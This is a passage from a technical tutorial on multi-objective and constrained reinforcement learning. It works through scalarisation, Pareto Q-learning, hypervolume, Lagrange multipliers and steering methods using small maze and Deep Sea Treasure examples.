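In long tasks, an agent can sometimes reach a compromise without choosing at random. The animal that eats forever could alternate between hay and carrot, which gives [5.26, 4.74]. Suppose it also had a third action that gives 0.4 of each food, worth [4, 4] if repeated forever. No other stationary deterministic policy dominates always taking the third action, but alternating does. In the maze and in Deep Sea Treasure, the agent can't alternate within a run because each run brings only one payoff.

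Even where randomising is acceptable, weighted-sum algorithms usually find few policies. Lu and colleagues give two reasons. First, most algorithms return deterministic policies, which are only the corners of the polytope. Second, as Kubo and colleagues also pointed out, many other mixtures tie with an optimal mixture at the exact weights where it is optimal. Lu and colleagues propose adding a bonus to every component of the reward, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. The best policy then changes gradually with the weights. However, the animal will sometimes go to a worse place to get the bonus, so its results fall slightly short of the front.

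#### Improving a policy one state at a time

With a single reward, an agent can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in one state. Lu and colleagues show that this fails under Pareto dominance. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5, and after every step the agent is equally likely to be in either state.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | [1, 5] | [5, 1] |
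| State 2 | [10, 1] | [5, 2] |

Suppose the agent starts in state 2 and takes action b in both states, which is worth [10, 3.5]. Switching to a in state 1 alone gives [8, 5.5], and switching in state 2 alone gives [17.5, 2]. Each change is worse on one objective, so an agent that accepts only dominating changes keeps its original policy. Switching in both states gives [15.5, 4], which is better on both objectives. An agent that uses a weighted sum doesn't get stuck at the original policy, because for any weights at least one of the single changes raises the score.

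*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses this geometry. The front lies on the boundary of the polytope, and corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. An algorithm can therefore find one corner with a weighted sum and then move along the front by changing the policy's action in one state at a time. In the example, the front runs from [8, 5.5] through [15.5, 4] to [17.5, 2], with one such change at each step. Finding the exact front this way takes much less computation, but it is the front for randomised policies, so place 4 is not on it.

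### Chebyshev scalarisation

Someone who wants a deterministic policy with a balanced outcome needs a score that isn't a weighted sum. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one in 2013, the Chebyshev score, which was already common in other kinds of optimisation. The method of Kubo and colleagues uses a smoothed version of it. The score of a vector v is its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z:

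score(v) = max over objectives i of w_i · |v_i − z_i|

The lowest score wins. With an ideal point of [1, 1] and weights of 0.7 for hay and 0.3 for carrot, the maze gives:

| Place | Weighted hay shortfall | Weighted carrot shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Place 4 has the best score. Any Pareto-optimal vector has the best score if the ideal point is above it on every objective and the weights are inversely proportional to its shortfalls from that point. Its weighted shortfalls are then all equal, so another vector could match its score only by being at least as good on every objective.

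With other weights, a dominated vector can tie for the best score. In the table above, a fifth place with [0.7, 0.45] would tie with place 4 at 0.21, although it has more carrot. Grand-Clément proves that the related rule of maximising the worst component has the same weakness.

In a learning problem, nobody knows the ideal point in advance. Van Moffaert and colleagues use the best value seen so far on each objective, plus a small constant. The agent's ranking of two options can therefore change when it discovers a third that it won't use. Suppose the animal has found every place except place 2, so its ideal point is [1, 0.6], ignoring the constant. Place 1 scores 0.18 and place 4 scores 0.21, so the animal prefers place 1. When it discovers place 2, the ideal point moves to [1, 1], and the animal prefers place 4.

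#### Why the Bellman equation fails

A more serious problem arises in tasks with many steps. With a weighted sum, the total score is the score of past rewards plus the score of future rewards. Past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them, and the Bellman equation relies on this. The largest shortfall can't be split into past and future parts in this way, so the best action may depend on the rewards already received.

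Suppose the submarine's weight for time is five times its weight for treasure, and the ideal point is a treasure of 124 after one step. At the start, the treasure of 50 has the best score. Its time shortfall is 5 × 13 = 65 and its treasure shortfall is 74, so it scores 74, the larger of the two. The treasure of 74 scores 80, and the treasure of 124 scores 90. The submarine then moves seven squares to the right, directly above the treasure of 50.

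The Q-values in that square count only the remaining steps, which are 7, 10 and 12 for the three treasures. The scores are now 74, 50 and 55, so the submarine heads for the treasure worth 74. Two steps later, the same calculation gives the treasure worth 124 the highest score. The submarine reaches it after 19 steps in total, and so has followed a plan that scored 90 at the start.

Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, acknowledge that Q-learning with this score is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, but report that it often works well. More recently, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine Chebyshev weights with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy and an estimate of its value together. They look for a Pareto-stationary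 policy, meaning one that no small change can improve on every objective at once.

### Scoring the average, or averaging the scores

A nonlinear score u can apply to the average outcome of many runs or to each run separately:

- scalarised expected return: u( E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] )
- expected scalarised return: E[ u( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ) ]

With a weighted sum, the score of the average outcome equals the average score of the individual runs. With other scores, the two can favour different policies. Suppose the animal goes to place 1 in one run out of three and to place 3 otherwise. Its average outcome is [0.73, 0.4], which has a Chebyshev score of 0.19, better than place 4's 0.21 (lower is better). But its individual runs score 0.30 or 0.28, for an average of 0.29, which is worse than place 4.

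This largely settles the dispute about weighted sums. If the user cares about the average outcome, a randomised policy beats place 4. The best policy is then on the convex front, so a weighted sum can also find it, though someone still has to find the right weights. If the user cares about each run, randomising can't help, because an average of several scores is never better than the best of them. Place 4 can then be the right choice, even though no weighted sum would find it.

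*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scores that reward an even spread across objectives, and argues that searching only deterministic policies is insufficient. In a maze with only places 1 and 2, for example, the smaller of the two average amounts of food is 0 under either deterministic policy, but 0.5 if the animal goes to each place in half of the runs. Each run still leaves one food at 0. Cassimon and colleagues give traffic lights as a case where the average over many runs matters, and contrast this with a search for a neural network design, which is run only once.

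#### Remembering what the agent already has

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, repair the Bellman equation for the case where each run counts. If the score is the product of two rewards, a future of [1, 1] looks better than a future of [10, 0]. But an agent that already has [0, 10] should choose the second, which brings its score to 100 instead of 11. They therefore make the value depend on the rewards c collected so far and the number of steps t remaining. Without discounting, the equation is

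V(s, c, t) = max over actions a of E[ V(s′, c + r(s, a), t − 1) ], with V(s, c, 0) = u(c)

The agent applies the score only once, at the end, when the total is complete.

In their example, a taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. A ride within A or within B takes one step, and so does the trip from A to B, which earns nothing. The taxi can serve 3 rides in A ([3, 0]), 1 in each neighbourhood ([1, 1]), or 2 in B ([0, 2]). No weighted sum picks [1, 1], but the product does. To get [1, 1], the taxi has to serve a ride in A and then leave, so it takes two different actions in the same place. The extended equation distinguishes the two situations because c is [0, 0] before the ride and [1, 0] after it.

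The extra information makes the table much larger. Peng and colleagues round the collected rewards down to a grid with spacing α, so for T steps and d objectives there are about (T/α)^d possible totals. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, that is 10,000 totals for two objectives and 10 billion for five. If the score changes smoothly, they can bound the rounding error.

They tested the method on a taxi that serves several queues of passengers. When the score was the geometric mean of the rides in two queues, the method scored 7.6. The best alternative, which switches between policies that each serve one queue, scored 6.4, and an equally weighted sum scored 0. With five queues, the method scored 2.3 and the next best 1.2. But when the score was the number of rides in the worst-served of two queues, the method scored only 3.0, while the switching policy scored 4.1. An exact method would have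 scored at least as high as the switching policy, so the coarse rounding in the tests presumably lowered the result.

### Pareto Q-learning

The extended equation requires someone to specify the score before learning starts. When nobody can, the agent has to learn the whole set of undominated policies. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed Pareto Q-learning for this case. It adapts White's recursion over sets of vectors to learning from experience.

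Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate part of the way towards a new one. When the estimates are sets of vectors, it isn't clear which old vector belongs with which new one, and the sets keep changing as the agent explores. Pareto Q-learning avoids this matching problem by storing the average immediate reward R(s, a) for each state s and action a separately from N(s, a), the set of undominated vectors that the agent can still obtain from the next state. After receiving a reward vector r and reaching state s′, the agent makes three calculations.

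1. It moves the average reward towards r by (r − R(s, a))/n, where n is the number of times it has taken this action in this state.
2. It pools the vector sets of all actions in s′, removes every dominated vector, and stores the rest as N(s, a).
3. Whenever it needs the set of Q-values for s and a, it multiplies each vector in N(s, a) by γ and adds R(s, a).

For walking down the corridor in the maze, with γ = 0.9, the Pareto set contains the three vectors that convex hull value iteration keeps, plus [0.63, 0.36] for place 4.

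#### Following one policy

After learning, the user picks a vector from the start state's set, and the agent has to find the actions that produce it. Choosing an undominated action in every state isn't enough. Suppose an animal passes two junctions, with payoffs of [4, 0] or [0, 1] at the first and [1, 0] or [0, 4] at the second. Neither junction has a dominated option. But if the animal takes [0, 1] and then [1, 0], it ends up with [1, 1], when it could have had [4, 4].

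The agent therefore keeps the chosen vector as a target. After each step, it subtracts the average immediate reward from the target and divides the result by γ to get the target for the next state. If the user picks [0.63, 0.36] in the corridor, where the immediate reward is 0, the target at the junction is [0.7, 0.4], and the animal goes to place 4. While the estimates are inexact, the agent takes the action whose vector is closest to the target.

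If an action has random outcomes, the agent stores a reward and a set for each next state it has seen, and estimates each state's probability from how often it occurred. It then combines the sets as White's recursion does, so Mifrani's counterexample applies too. But the error doesn't arise for policies that can use the history, and the target gives the agent a kind of memory.

#### Growing sets

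The sets grow with the number of undominated policies, which can be very large. If the animal that eats hay or a carrot at every step stops after 20 steps, it has 2²⁰ possible sequences of meals, just over a million, and with γ = 0.9 each has a different value vector. The two components always add up to the same total, so no vector dominates another and Pareto Q-learning has to keep them all, even though their convex hull has only two corners. Random outcomes multiply the work, since ten vectors for each of three possible next states give 1,000 combinations to compute before any pruning.

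Van Moffaert and Nowé therefore intend the method for tasks that end and have a limited number of Pareto-optimal policies. They suggest requiring the agent to take the same action each time it returns to a state, which limits the growth but also rules out policies that alternate between actions in the same state. They argue that the algorithm converges but give no formal proof.

### Hypervolume and the test results

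Researchers commonly compare sets of policies by their hypervolume. They choose a reference point worse than any reasonable outcome and measure the size of the region between that point and the front. This region contains every point that is better than the reference point but no better than some vector in the set. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. In the maze, with [0, 0] as the reference point, place 3 covers a square of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and place 4 adds a strip of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, for a total of 0.40.

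Places 1 and 2 add nothing, because each has 0 of one food, the same as the reference point. A method that found only places 3 and 4 would get the same 0.40 as one that found all four. Moving the reference point changes this, so the measure depends on a choice unrelated to the user's preferences.

Van Moffaert and Nowé compared the methods on Deep Sea Treasure, measuring hypervolume from a reference point of 25 steps and no treasure. The full front has a hypervolume of 1,155. The weighted sum, run with ten evenly spaced sets of weights, reached 768 and converged on the policies for the nearest and farthest treasures. By the definition of hypervolume, those two policies alone cover 762. Chebyshev scores with the same weights reached 957, still well short of the full front, although Van Moffaert and colleagues had written in 2013 that the method can discover all Pareto-optimal solutions. Pareto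 Q-learning started more slowly but eventually found all ten policies on the front in a single run.

Pareto Q-learning did so with its simplest exploration rule, which picks at random among actions that have at least one undominated vector. Two other rules steered exploration towards actions whose sets had a larger hypervolume or more undominated vectors. They did slightly worse in the end because they concentrated on some parts of the front and stopped updating others. Pareto Q-learning also recovered the front in a task where 5% of moves did not go as intended, and in a version of the treasure hunt with water pressure as a third objective.

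#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with standard software, 11 sets of weights and a discount factor of 0.9:

| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | Stated true front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |

The results confirm the old finding about weighted sums and weaken the case for Chebyshev scores, which added only one policy, though it was not always the same one. Both methods also found some policies during training and then lost them.

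Pareto Q-learning did better than the table suggests. The policy it missed goes to the treasure of 24, which takes 13 steps to reach and is worth 6.78 after discounting. The treasure of 16 takes only 9 steps and is worth 6.89 after discounting, so going there is better on both objectives. With this discount factor, the front has nine policies, and Pareto Q-learning found all of them.

Although one method found two policies and another found nine, their hypervolumes differ by only 3% because of the reference point. Shah and Jeewa set its time value to −50, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the total time penalty can never exceed 10. Most of the measured area therefore lies below any time value the submarine could receive, and the treasure of 124 covers nearly all of it. With −10 as the reference, the two extreme policies would cover 57% of the full area instead of 97%.

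Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, also point out that an agent that takes the user's weights as input may have a high hypervolume even if its policies are good for some weights and poor for others. They add a measure of the share of the agent's policies that none of its others dominates, and a score for how well the results follow the order of the user's preferences.

Shah and Jeewa's second test, a set of four rooms with three kinds of objects to collect, reversed the ranking. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71 with 12 policies, while Chebyshev scores reached 49 with 9. Nobody knows the true front of this task, so it isn't clear how much either method missed. They left out Pareto Q-learning because the task had too many states and actions for its tables.

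Some of the shortfall that researchers blame on weighted sums may come from neural network training. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that the learning signals of different objectives pulled in opposite directions in 36% to 53% of training steps on robot control tasks. Adding the weighted signals at the start cancelled 60% to 65% of their strength. Their method limits the size of each objective's update separately and applies the weights afterwards. With a single network, it found better Pareto fronts than earlier methods on tasks with up to nine objectives. But limiting the updates is a nonlinear step, so the experiment doesn't isolate what a weighted sum can do by itself.

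## Constraints and target sets: keeping some rewards within limits

People who can't say how many carrots a unit of hay is worth may still know that the guinea pig needs a certain amount of carrot. A constrained MDP states such a requirement directly. The agent maximises one reward, while each of the others has to reach a given level on average. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on it, gives the problem as

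maximise V₀(π) subject to V₁(π) ≥ c₁, …, Vₙ(π) ≥ cₙ

Here V₀(π) is the expected discounted sum of the main reward under policy π, V₁ to Vₙ are the corresponding sums for the other rewards, and c₁ to cₙ are the limits. An upper limit on a cost fits the same form if the cost counts as a negative reward.

Suppose the animal in the maze should eat as much hay as possible while averaging at least 0.4 carrots per run. Place 1 has no carrot. Of the other three, place 4 has the most hay, so it is the best single place, although it doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the two rewards. But an animal that goes to place 1 in a third of its runs and to place 3 in the rest averages 0.733 units of hay and exactly 0.4 carrots.

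### The linear program, and the need to randomise

A linear program can find this mixture. Its unknowns x(s, a) are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. Since the value vector is linear in these frequencies, so are the objective and the limits. In the maze, with x₁ to x₄ as the shares of runs that go to each place, the program is

maximise x₁ + 0.6x₃ + 0.7x₄

subject to x₂ + 0.6x₃ + 0.4x₄ ≥ 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1, with no share below 0

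In a task with several states, the frequencies also have to fit together, because an agent can't act in a room more often than it is there. This gives one equation for each state s:

sum over a of x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(start in s) + γ · sum over s′, a′ of x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

The factor 1 − γ makes all the frequencies add up to 1. After standard software solves the program, the probability of choosing an action in a state is that action's frequency divided by the total for all actions in that state.

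The linear program also shows how much randomising is necessary. If it has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, where no more unknowns are above zero than there are equations and limits. The maze has one equation and one limit, so the animal never needs more than two places. With more states, each state the agent visits needs one positive frequency, and each limit allows one extra positive frequency. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a matching result for long-run averages, that an agent with K limits never has to randomise in more than K states.

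The best policy may also depend on where runs start, which isn't so with a single reward. In the blog post's example, there are two rooms and only the first step counts. In the right room, the agent gets 1 unit of each reward. In the left room, it can stay and get nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from the second. The second reward must average at least 0. If half the runs start on the left, the agent can always move, because runs that start on the right make up for the losses. If 80% start on the left, it has to stay there three times in four. The right action in one room therefore depends on how often the agent starts in the other, and a state-by-state calculation like the Bellman equation can't take that into account.

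Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, treat the 1998 method of Gabor and colleagues as a learning algorithm for constrained MDPs, since its cap on food works like a limit. They criticise it for looking only for the best deterministic policy when the optimal policy may be randomised. In the maze, the best deterministic policy gets 0.7 units of hay and the best randomised one gets 0.733. The gap can be much larger. If the requirement rises from 0.6 to 0.61 carrots, place 2 is the only single place that meets it, and the best deterministic policy's hay falls from 0.6 to zero. An animal that goes to place 2 once in 40 runs and to place 3 otherwise averages 0.61 carrots and 0.585 units of hay.

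Deterministic policies are also harder to find. The blog post shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of difficult search problems. The proof imagines an agent that travels between N towns on one-way roads, with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. If it returns home every m steps, its value is 1/(1 − 0.5^m). A lower and an upper limit can together force the value to equal that for m = N. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a town, so it can't visit any town twice on the way home. Only a tour through all N towns then meets the limits, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. If the agent may randomise, the question becomes an ordinary linear program. Dolgov and Durfee wanted deterministic policies, so they had to use mixed integer programming, which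 is slower.

### Lagrange multipliers

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't write down the linear program. The Lagrangian method gives each limit a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds the weighted surplus or shortfall to the main reward. In the maze, the score of a place is hay + λ · (carrot − 0.4). For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can maximise.

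| λ | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2/3 | 0.733 | 0.4 | 0.733 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 |

A policy that meets the limit has a score at least as high as the amount of hay it gets, so the highest score in each row is an upper bound on the hay that the animal can get within the limit. The bound is lowest at λ = 2/3, where it is 0.733, the same amount of hay that the best mixture achieves. In constrained MDPs, the lowest bound always equals the optimum. The multiplier is also the rate at which hay falls as the carrot requirement rises, so requiring 0.43 carrots instead of 0.4 would reduce the hay by 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02 units.

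But the right multiplier doesn't determine the animal's policy. A multiplier of 2/3 is equivalent to a weight of 0.6 for hay, and at that weight places 1 and 3 and all their mixtures tie. An algorithm that returns a deterministic policy gives the animal either no carrot or only 0.6 units of hay. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only the even mixture is safe if the opponent can adapt.

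*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the weights are even less informative. A robot has a base and two regions to watch. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss solves the task. However, if both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half the time at the base. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, all three places are worth the same, so every policy scores equally.

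They conclude that constraints can solve problems that fixed weights can't. This is consistent with the result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum if randomising is allowed. When both multipliers are 1, the right policy maximises the sum, but so does every wrong one, so maximising the sum isn't enough to identify the right policy.

#### A multiplier that keeps moving

In practice, the learner adjusts the multiplier as it goes. After each run in the maze it would set

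λ ← max( 0, λ − η · (carrot eaten − 0.4) )

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the animal eats too little carrot and falls when it eats more than it has to. Suppose η is 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the animal always goes to the place with the highest score. It goes to place 1 four times, which raises λ to 0.8. Two runs to place 3 then lower λ to 0.6, and another run to place 1 raises it to 0.8 again. From then on the animal repeats this cycle of three runs, with averages of exactly 0.733 units of hay and 0.4 carrots.

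The behaviour over time is optimal, although no single policy used during training is. If a designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the animal will always go to place 1 or always go to place 3.

Averaging over the training history fixes this. In the maze, the average policy goes to place 1 with probability 1/3 and to place 3 with probability 2/3. In longer tasks, the designer has to average the frequencies of states and actions, or let the agent pick an old policy at random and follow it for a long stretch. Averaging the action probabilities in each state isn't enough. In the monitoring task, suppose the robot has spent two thirds of its training on the policy that returns to base at every chance, and a sixth on staying in each region. With averaged probabilities, it would stay in a region only one time in six, so it would spend 45% of its time at the base and 27% in each region,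 short of the required third. Averaging is even harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that one would have to store every network from the training.

Their solution is to make the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every value of λ. In the maze, the best choice is place 1 when λ is below 2/3, place 3 when it is between 2/3 and 1.5, and place 2 when it is above 1.5. After training, the agent keeps updating λ and follows the policy for its current value. The cycle of three runs is then the intended behaviour, and the agent doesn't need to choose at random. In the example, λ works as a memory because it is always half the total carrot shortfall so far.

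Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability 1. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a limit. With B = 0.6 and η = 0.5, the average reward could be up to 0.09 units of hay below the optimum, though in the maze the animal loses nothing. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

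A test of the method used a robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps each, the robot always met all four requirements. But the main reward was set to zero, so the test shows only that the method keeps within limits, not that it also earns a high reward.

An agent that keeps adjusting a single policy, without including the multipliers λ in the state, has to relearn its behaviour every time λ crosses a critical value. In the simulation of the simpler task with two regions, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between.

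The blog post suggests changing the speeds at which the policy and the multiplier learn. If the policy learns slowly and the multiplier quickly, the multiplier corrects each small deviation before the policy reaches an extreme. In a simulation with one state and two actions, where the agent had to take the costly action at least half the time, this arrangement settled on the right probability, though slowly and with some oscillation. With a slow multiplier and a fast policy, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. The post notes that almost all learning papers on constrained MDPs that use two speeds choose this second arrangement, but acknowledges that a complete proof for the first was missing.

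Another remedy is to remove the ties. Lu and colleagues' bonus for spreading choices evenly does this, so that some multiplier gives the required amount of carrot. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) cites seven papers since 2022 with methods that guarantee convergence of the final policy, not just of an average over training, and develops another such method. It still describes producing a randomised policy efficiently as "a central challenge".

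### Steering the average into a target set

Mannor and Shimkin had arrived at a related method from game theory. They presented it in 2001 in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* and extended it in the 2004 paper. It builds on David Blackwell's 1956 work on repeated games in which each round gives the player a vector of payoffs. Blackwell asked which regions of the payoff space a player can steer the average payoff into, whatever the opponent does.

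The designer first chooses a target set, a region in which the agent's average reward vector should end up. From time to time the agent checks its average so far. If the average is outside the set, the agent finds the nearest point in the set and uses the direction towards it as weights. It then follows the best policy for that weighted sum until the next check. Take a target of at least 0.7 units of hay and 0.4 carrots:

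| Average so far | Shortfall in hay and carrot | Weights | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.35] | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 |
| [0.65, 0.35] | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 |
| [0.75, 0.3] | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| [0.72, 0.41] | none | none | any |

Under steering, each decision maximises a weighted sum, so the animal never goes to place 4. But the weights change with the average, and in the long run the average approaches any convex target set that overlaps the triangle of attainable averages.

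Mannor and Shimkin designed the method for environments with other agents, whose behaviour may follow no fixed pattern. For each direction, the agent needs the policy that guarantees the most whatever the others do. Here, a policy that reacts to the running average can reach targets that no stationary policy can. If no other agent interferes, a stationary randomised policy is enough, and Mannor and Shimkin acknowledge that simpler learning schemes might then work.

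To learn without a model, the agent keeps one ordinary learner for each direction and rewards it with the weighted sum in that direction. There are infinitely many directions, so the agent uses a finite grid of them and picks the nearest. The average then ends within a small distance ε of the target. The upper bound on the number of learners grows as (1/ε)^k for k objectives, so halving ε can require four times as many learners with two objectives and 32 times as many with five. If the learners use Q-learning, all of them can learn from every step, as Humphrys's did. A variant saves memory by using a single learner, which spends a long period learning to move in one direction and then starts again with a new one.

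#### Finding the best target that is within reach

Someone who wants as much hay as possible doesn't know in advance how much to aim for. Mannor and Shimkin therefore use a nested family of target sets, each of which contains all the more demanding ones. In the maze, every set requires at least 0.4 carrots, but the required amount of hay, h, varies. The agent aims for the most demanding set it estimates it can reach.

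Each learner gives an upper bound on h. If the best weighted score is v when hay has weight w and carrot has weight 1 − w, then h can't exceed (v − 0.4(1 − w))/w. With w = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the bounds are 0.8, 0.733 and 0.829. The lowest, 0.733, is the correct answer. These are the Lagrangian method's bounds in another form, with λ = (1 − w)/w, so a designer can think of the learners as a grid of fixed multipliers. If the grid left out 0.6, the animal would aim for 0.8, which is too high. The agent also has to keep trying all the directions, even those it no longer needs for steering, because a poor estimate in any of them can distort the target.

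#### A greenhouse and a queue

Mannor and Shimkin explain the idea with a thermostat. Suppose the average temperature should be between 20 and 22 degrees. The cooler brings the room to between 15 and 18 degrees, and the heater brings it to between 24 and 27. The agent turns on the cooler when the average so far is above 22 and the heater when the average is below 20. The agent doesn't need to know how strong either device is. The average stays in range, although the room itself is never between 18 and 24 degrees.

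In a simulated greenhouse, the agent tried to keep average temperature and humidity within a target region while an opponent controlled the weather and tried to push the average out. No stationary policy could guarantee success. The agent used only nine directions, and in three runs of 100,000 steps its average moved quickly to the target and then stayed mostly on its edge. Mannor and Shimkin noted in the 2001 version of the test that even fewer directions would have been enough.

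The second test in the 2004 paper was a constrained MDP without an opponent. A queue has room for nine messages, and the agent serves it at a rate of 0.5 or 0.8. The reward is half the number of empty places, and the average service rate has to stay below a limit. With ten directions, the agent's estimates of the best possible reward settled at these values:

| Limit on average service rate | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
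|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated best reward | 4.02 | 3.92 | 3.45 |
| Corresponding average queue | 0.96 | 1.16 | 2.10 |

A stricter limit leads to a longer queue. Mannor and Shimkin don't compare the numbers with an exact solution, but the stated probabilities allow a check. A simple rule that serves at the low rate only when the queue is empty has an average service rate of 0.64 and a reward of 4.20. It meets both of the looser limits and its reward is higher than both estimates, so the learners were still some way from the optimum under those limits. For the limit of 0.55, the best rule of this type has a reward of about 3.46, which is close to the estimate.

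The guarantees depend on two assumptions. First, all the rewards must be long-run averages, so nothing that happens in any finite period counts. An animal that eats no carrots for its first thousand runs can still meet its requirement. Second, the agent must keep returning to a particular state, such as the cage in the maze, whatever anyone does. This excludes tasks in which a mistake can have permanent effects, such as one where a robot can fall down the stairs and break.

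### Later learning methods

Most later work adjusts multipliers instead of using steering. In 2005 Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for constrained MDPs with long-run average costs. It stored its estimates in tables, and other researchers extended it to larger problems by approximating those estimates.

A year later, Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* compared four approaches on random problems with up to 50 states and one limit on costs: the linear program, a weighted sum with adjustable weights, a larger state that includes the costs so far, and a recursion based on the 1998 method. The linear program did best. The weighted sum did almost as well, which surprised Geibel because it produced only deterministic policies. But the linear program's solutions very rarely randomised. With one limit, the agent never needs to randomise in more than one state,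 which matters less in a problem with 50 states than at the single junction of the maze. The 1998 recursion gave acceptable but less stable results, but Geibel had designed the test around upper limits on cost, and the recursion was meant for minimum gains, such as the food the ass needs.

Researchers later adapted these ideas to neural networks. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, allows only a small change to the policy at each update. Within that range, it looks for the change that improves the reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. In reward-constrained policy optimisation, published in 2019, Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor (of the steering method) subtract the cost times a multiplier from the reward at every step. The multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, an arrangement the blog post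 warns about. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues presented in 2023, applies multipliers to language models. People judge the model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers use these judgments to train one model that predicts reward and another that predicts cost. They then train the language model to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

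#### Putting the shortfall into the state

Recent theory measures how fast an agent can learn when its mistakes along the way count. After T steps, the regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the limits, and the violation is the total amount by which the agent has missed a limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm for which both grow only as fast as √T, up to logarithmic factors, in a broad class of problems with long-run averages. No algorithm can improve on that rate for both. The best earlier efficient methods had a rate of T^(2/3), which, ignoring constants, is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million steps.

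Multipliers cause the slower rate because every change to λ changes the reward, and with it all the values the agent has learned. Yu and colleagues keep the reward function fixed and add the total shortfall z to the state. A function Φ(z) turns the shortfall into a penalty, which is zero when the agent has a surplus, grows quadratically for small shortfalls, and grows linearly for larger ones. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the increase in Φ. In the sum of these rewards, the intermediate penalties cancel, leaving the total ordinary reward minus the penalty for the final shortfall.

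In the maze, let the penalty for a small shortfall z be Φ(z) = z²/4, and suppose the animal is 1.2 carrots short. Going to place 1 raises the shortfall to 1.6 and the penalty from 0.36 to 0.64, so the run is worth 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Going to place 3 lowers the shortfall to 1 and the penalty to 0.25, so the run is worth 0.6 + 0.11 = 0.71. An animal that looks only one run ahead therefore goes to place 1. At the new shortfall of 1.6, place 3 is worth 0.75 and place 1 only 0.64, so the animal goes to place 3, and it does so again at 1.4. This returns the shortfall to 1.2, repeating the cycle that the moving multiplier produced.

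The algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense. A direct version needs on the order of S²A·T^2.5 operations for S states, A actions and T steps, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ for ten states, four actions and a million steps. The agent also has to know the rewards and some bounds on the solution in advance.

The choice of long-run averages matters here too, because a limit on a discounted sum may not ensure the same limit on the long-run average. With γ = 0.9, the first five runs have 41% of the total weight. An animal that goes to place 2 five times and then to place 1 forever has a discounted average of 0.41 carrots, but it eats no carrots after the fifth run, so its long-run average is 0.

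### Limits on the average and limits on every run

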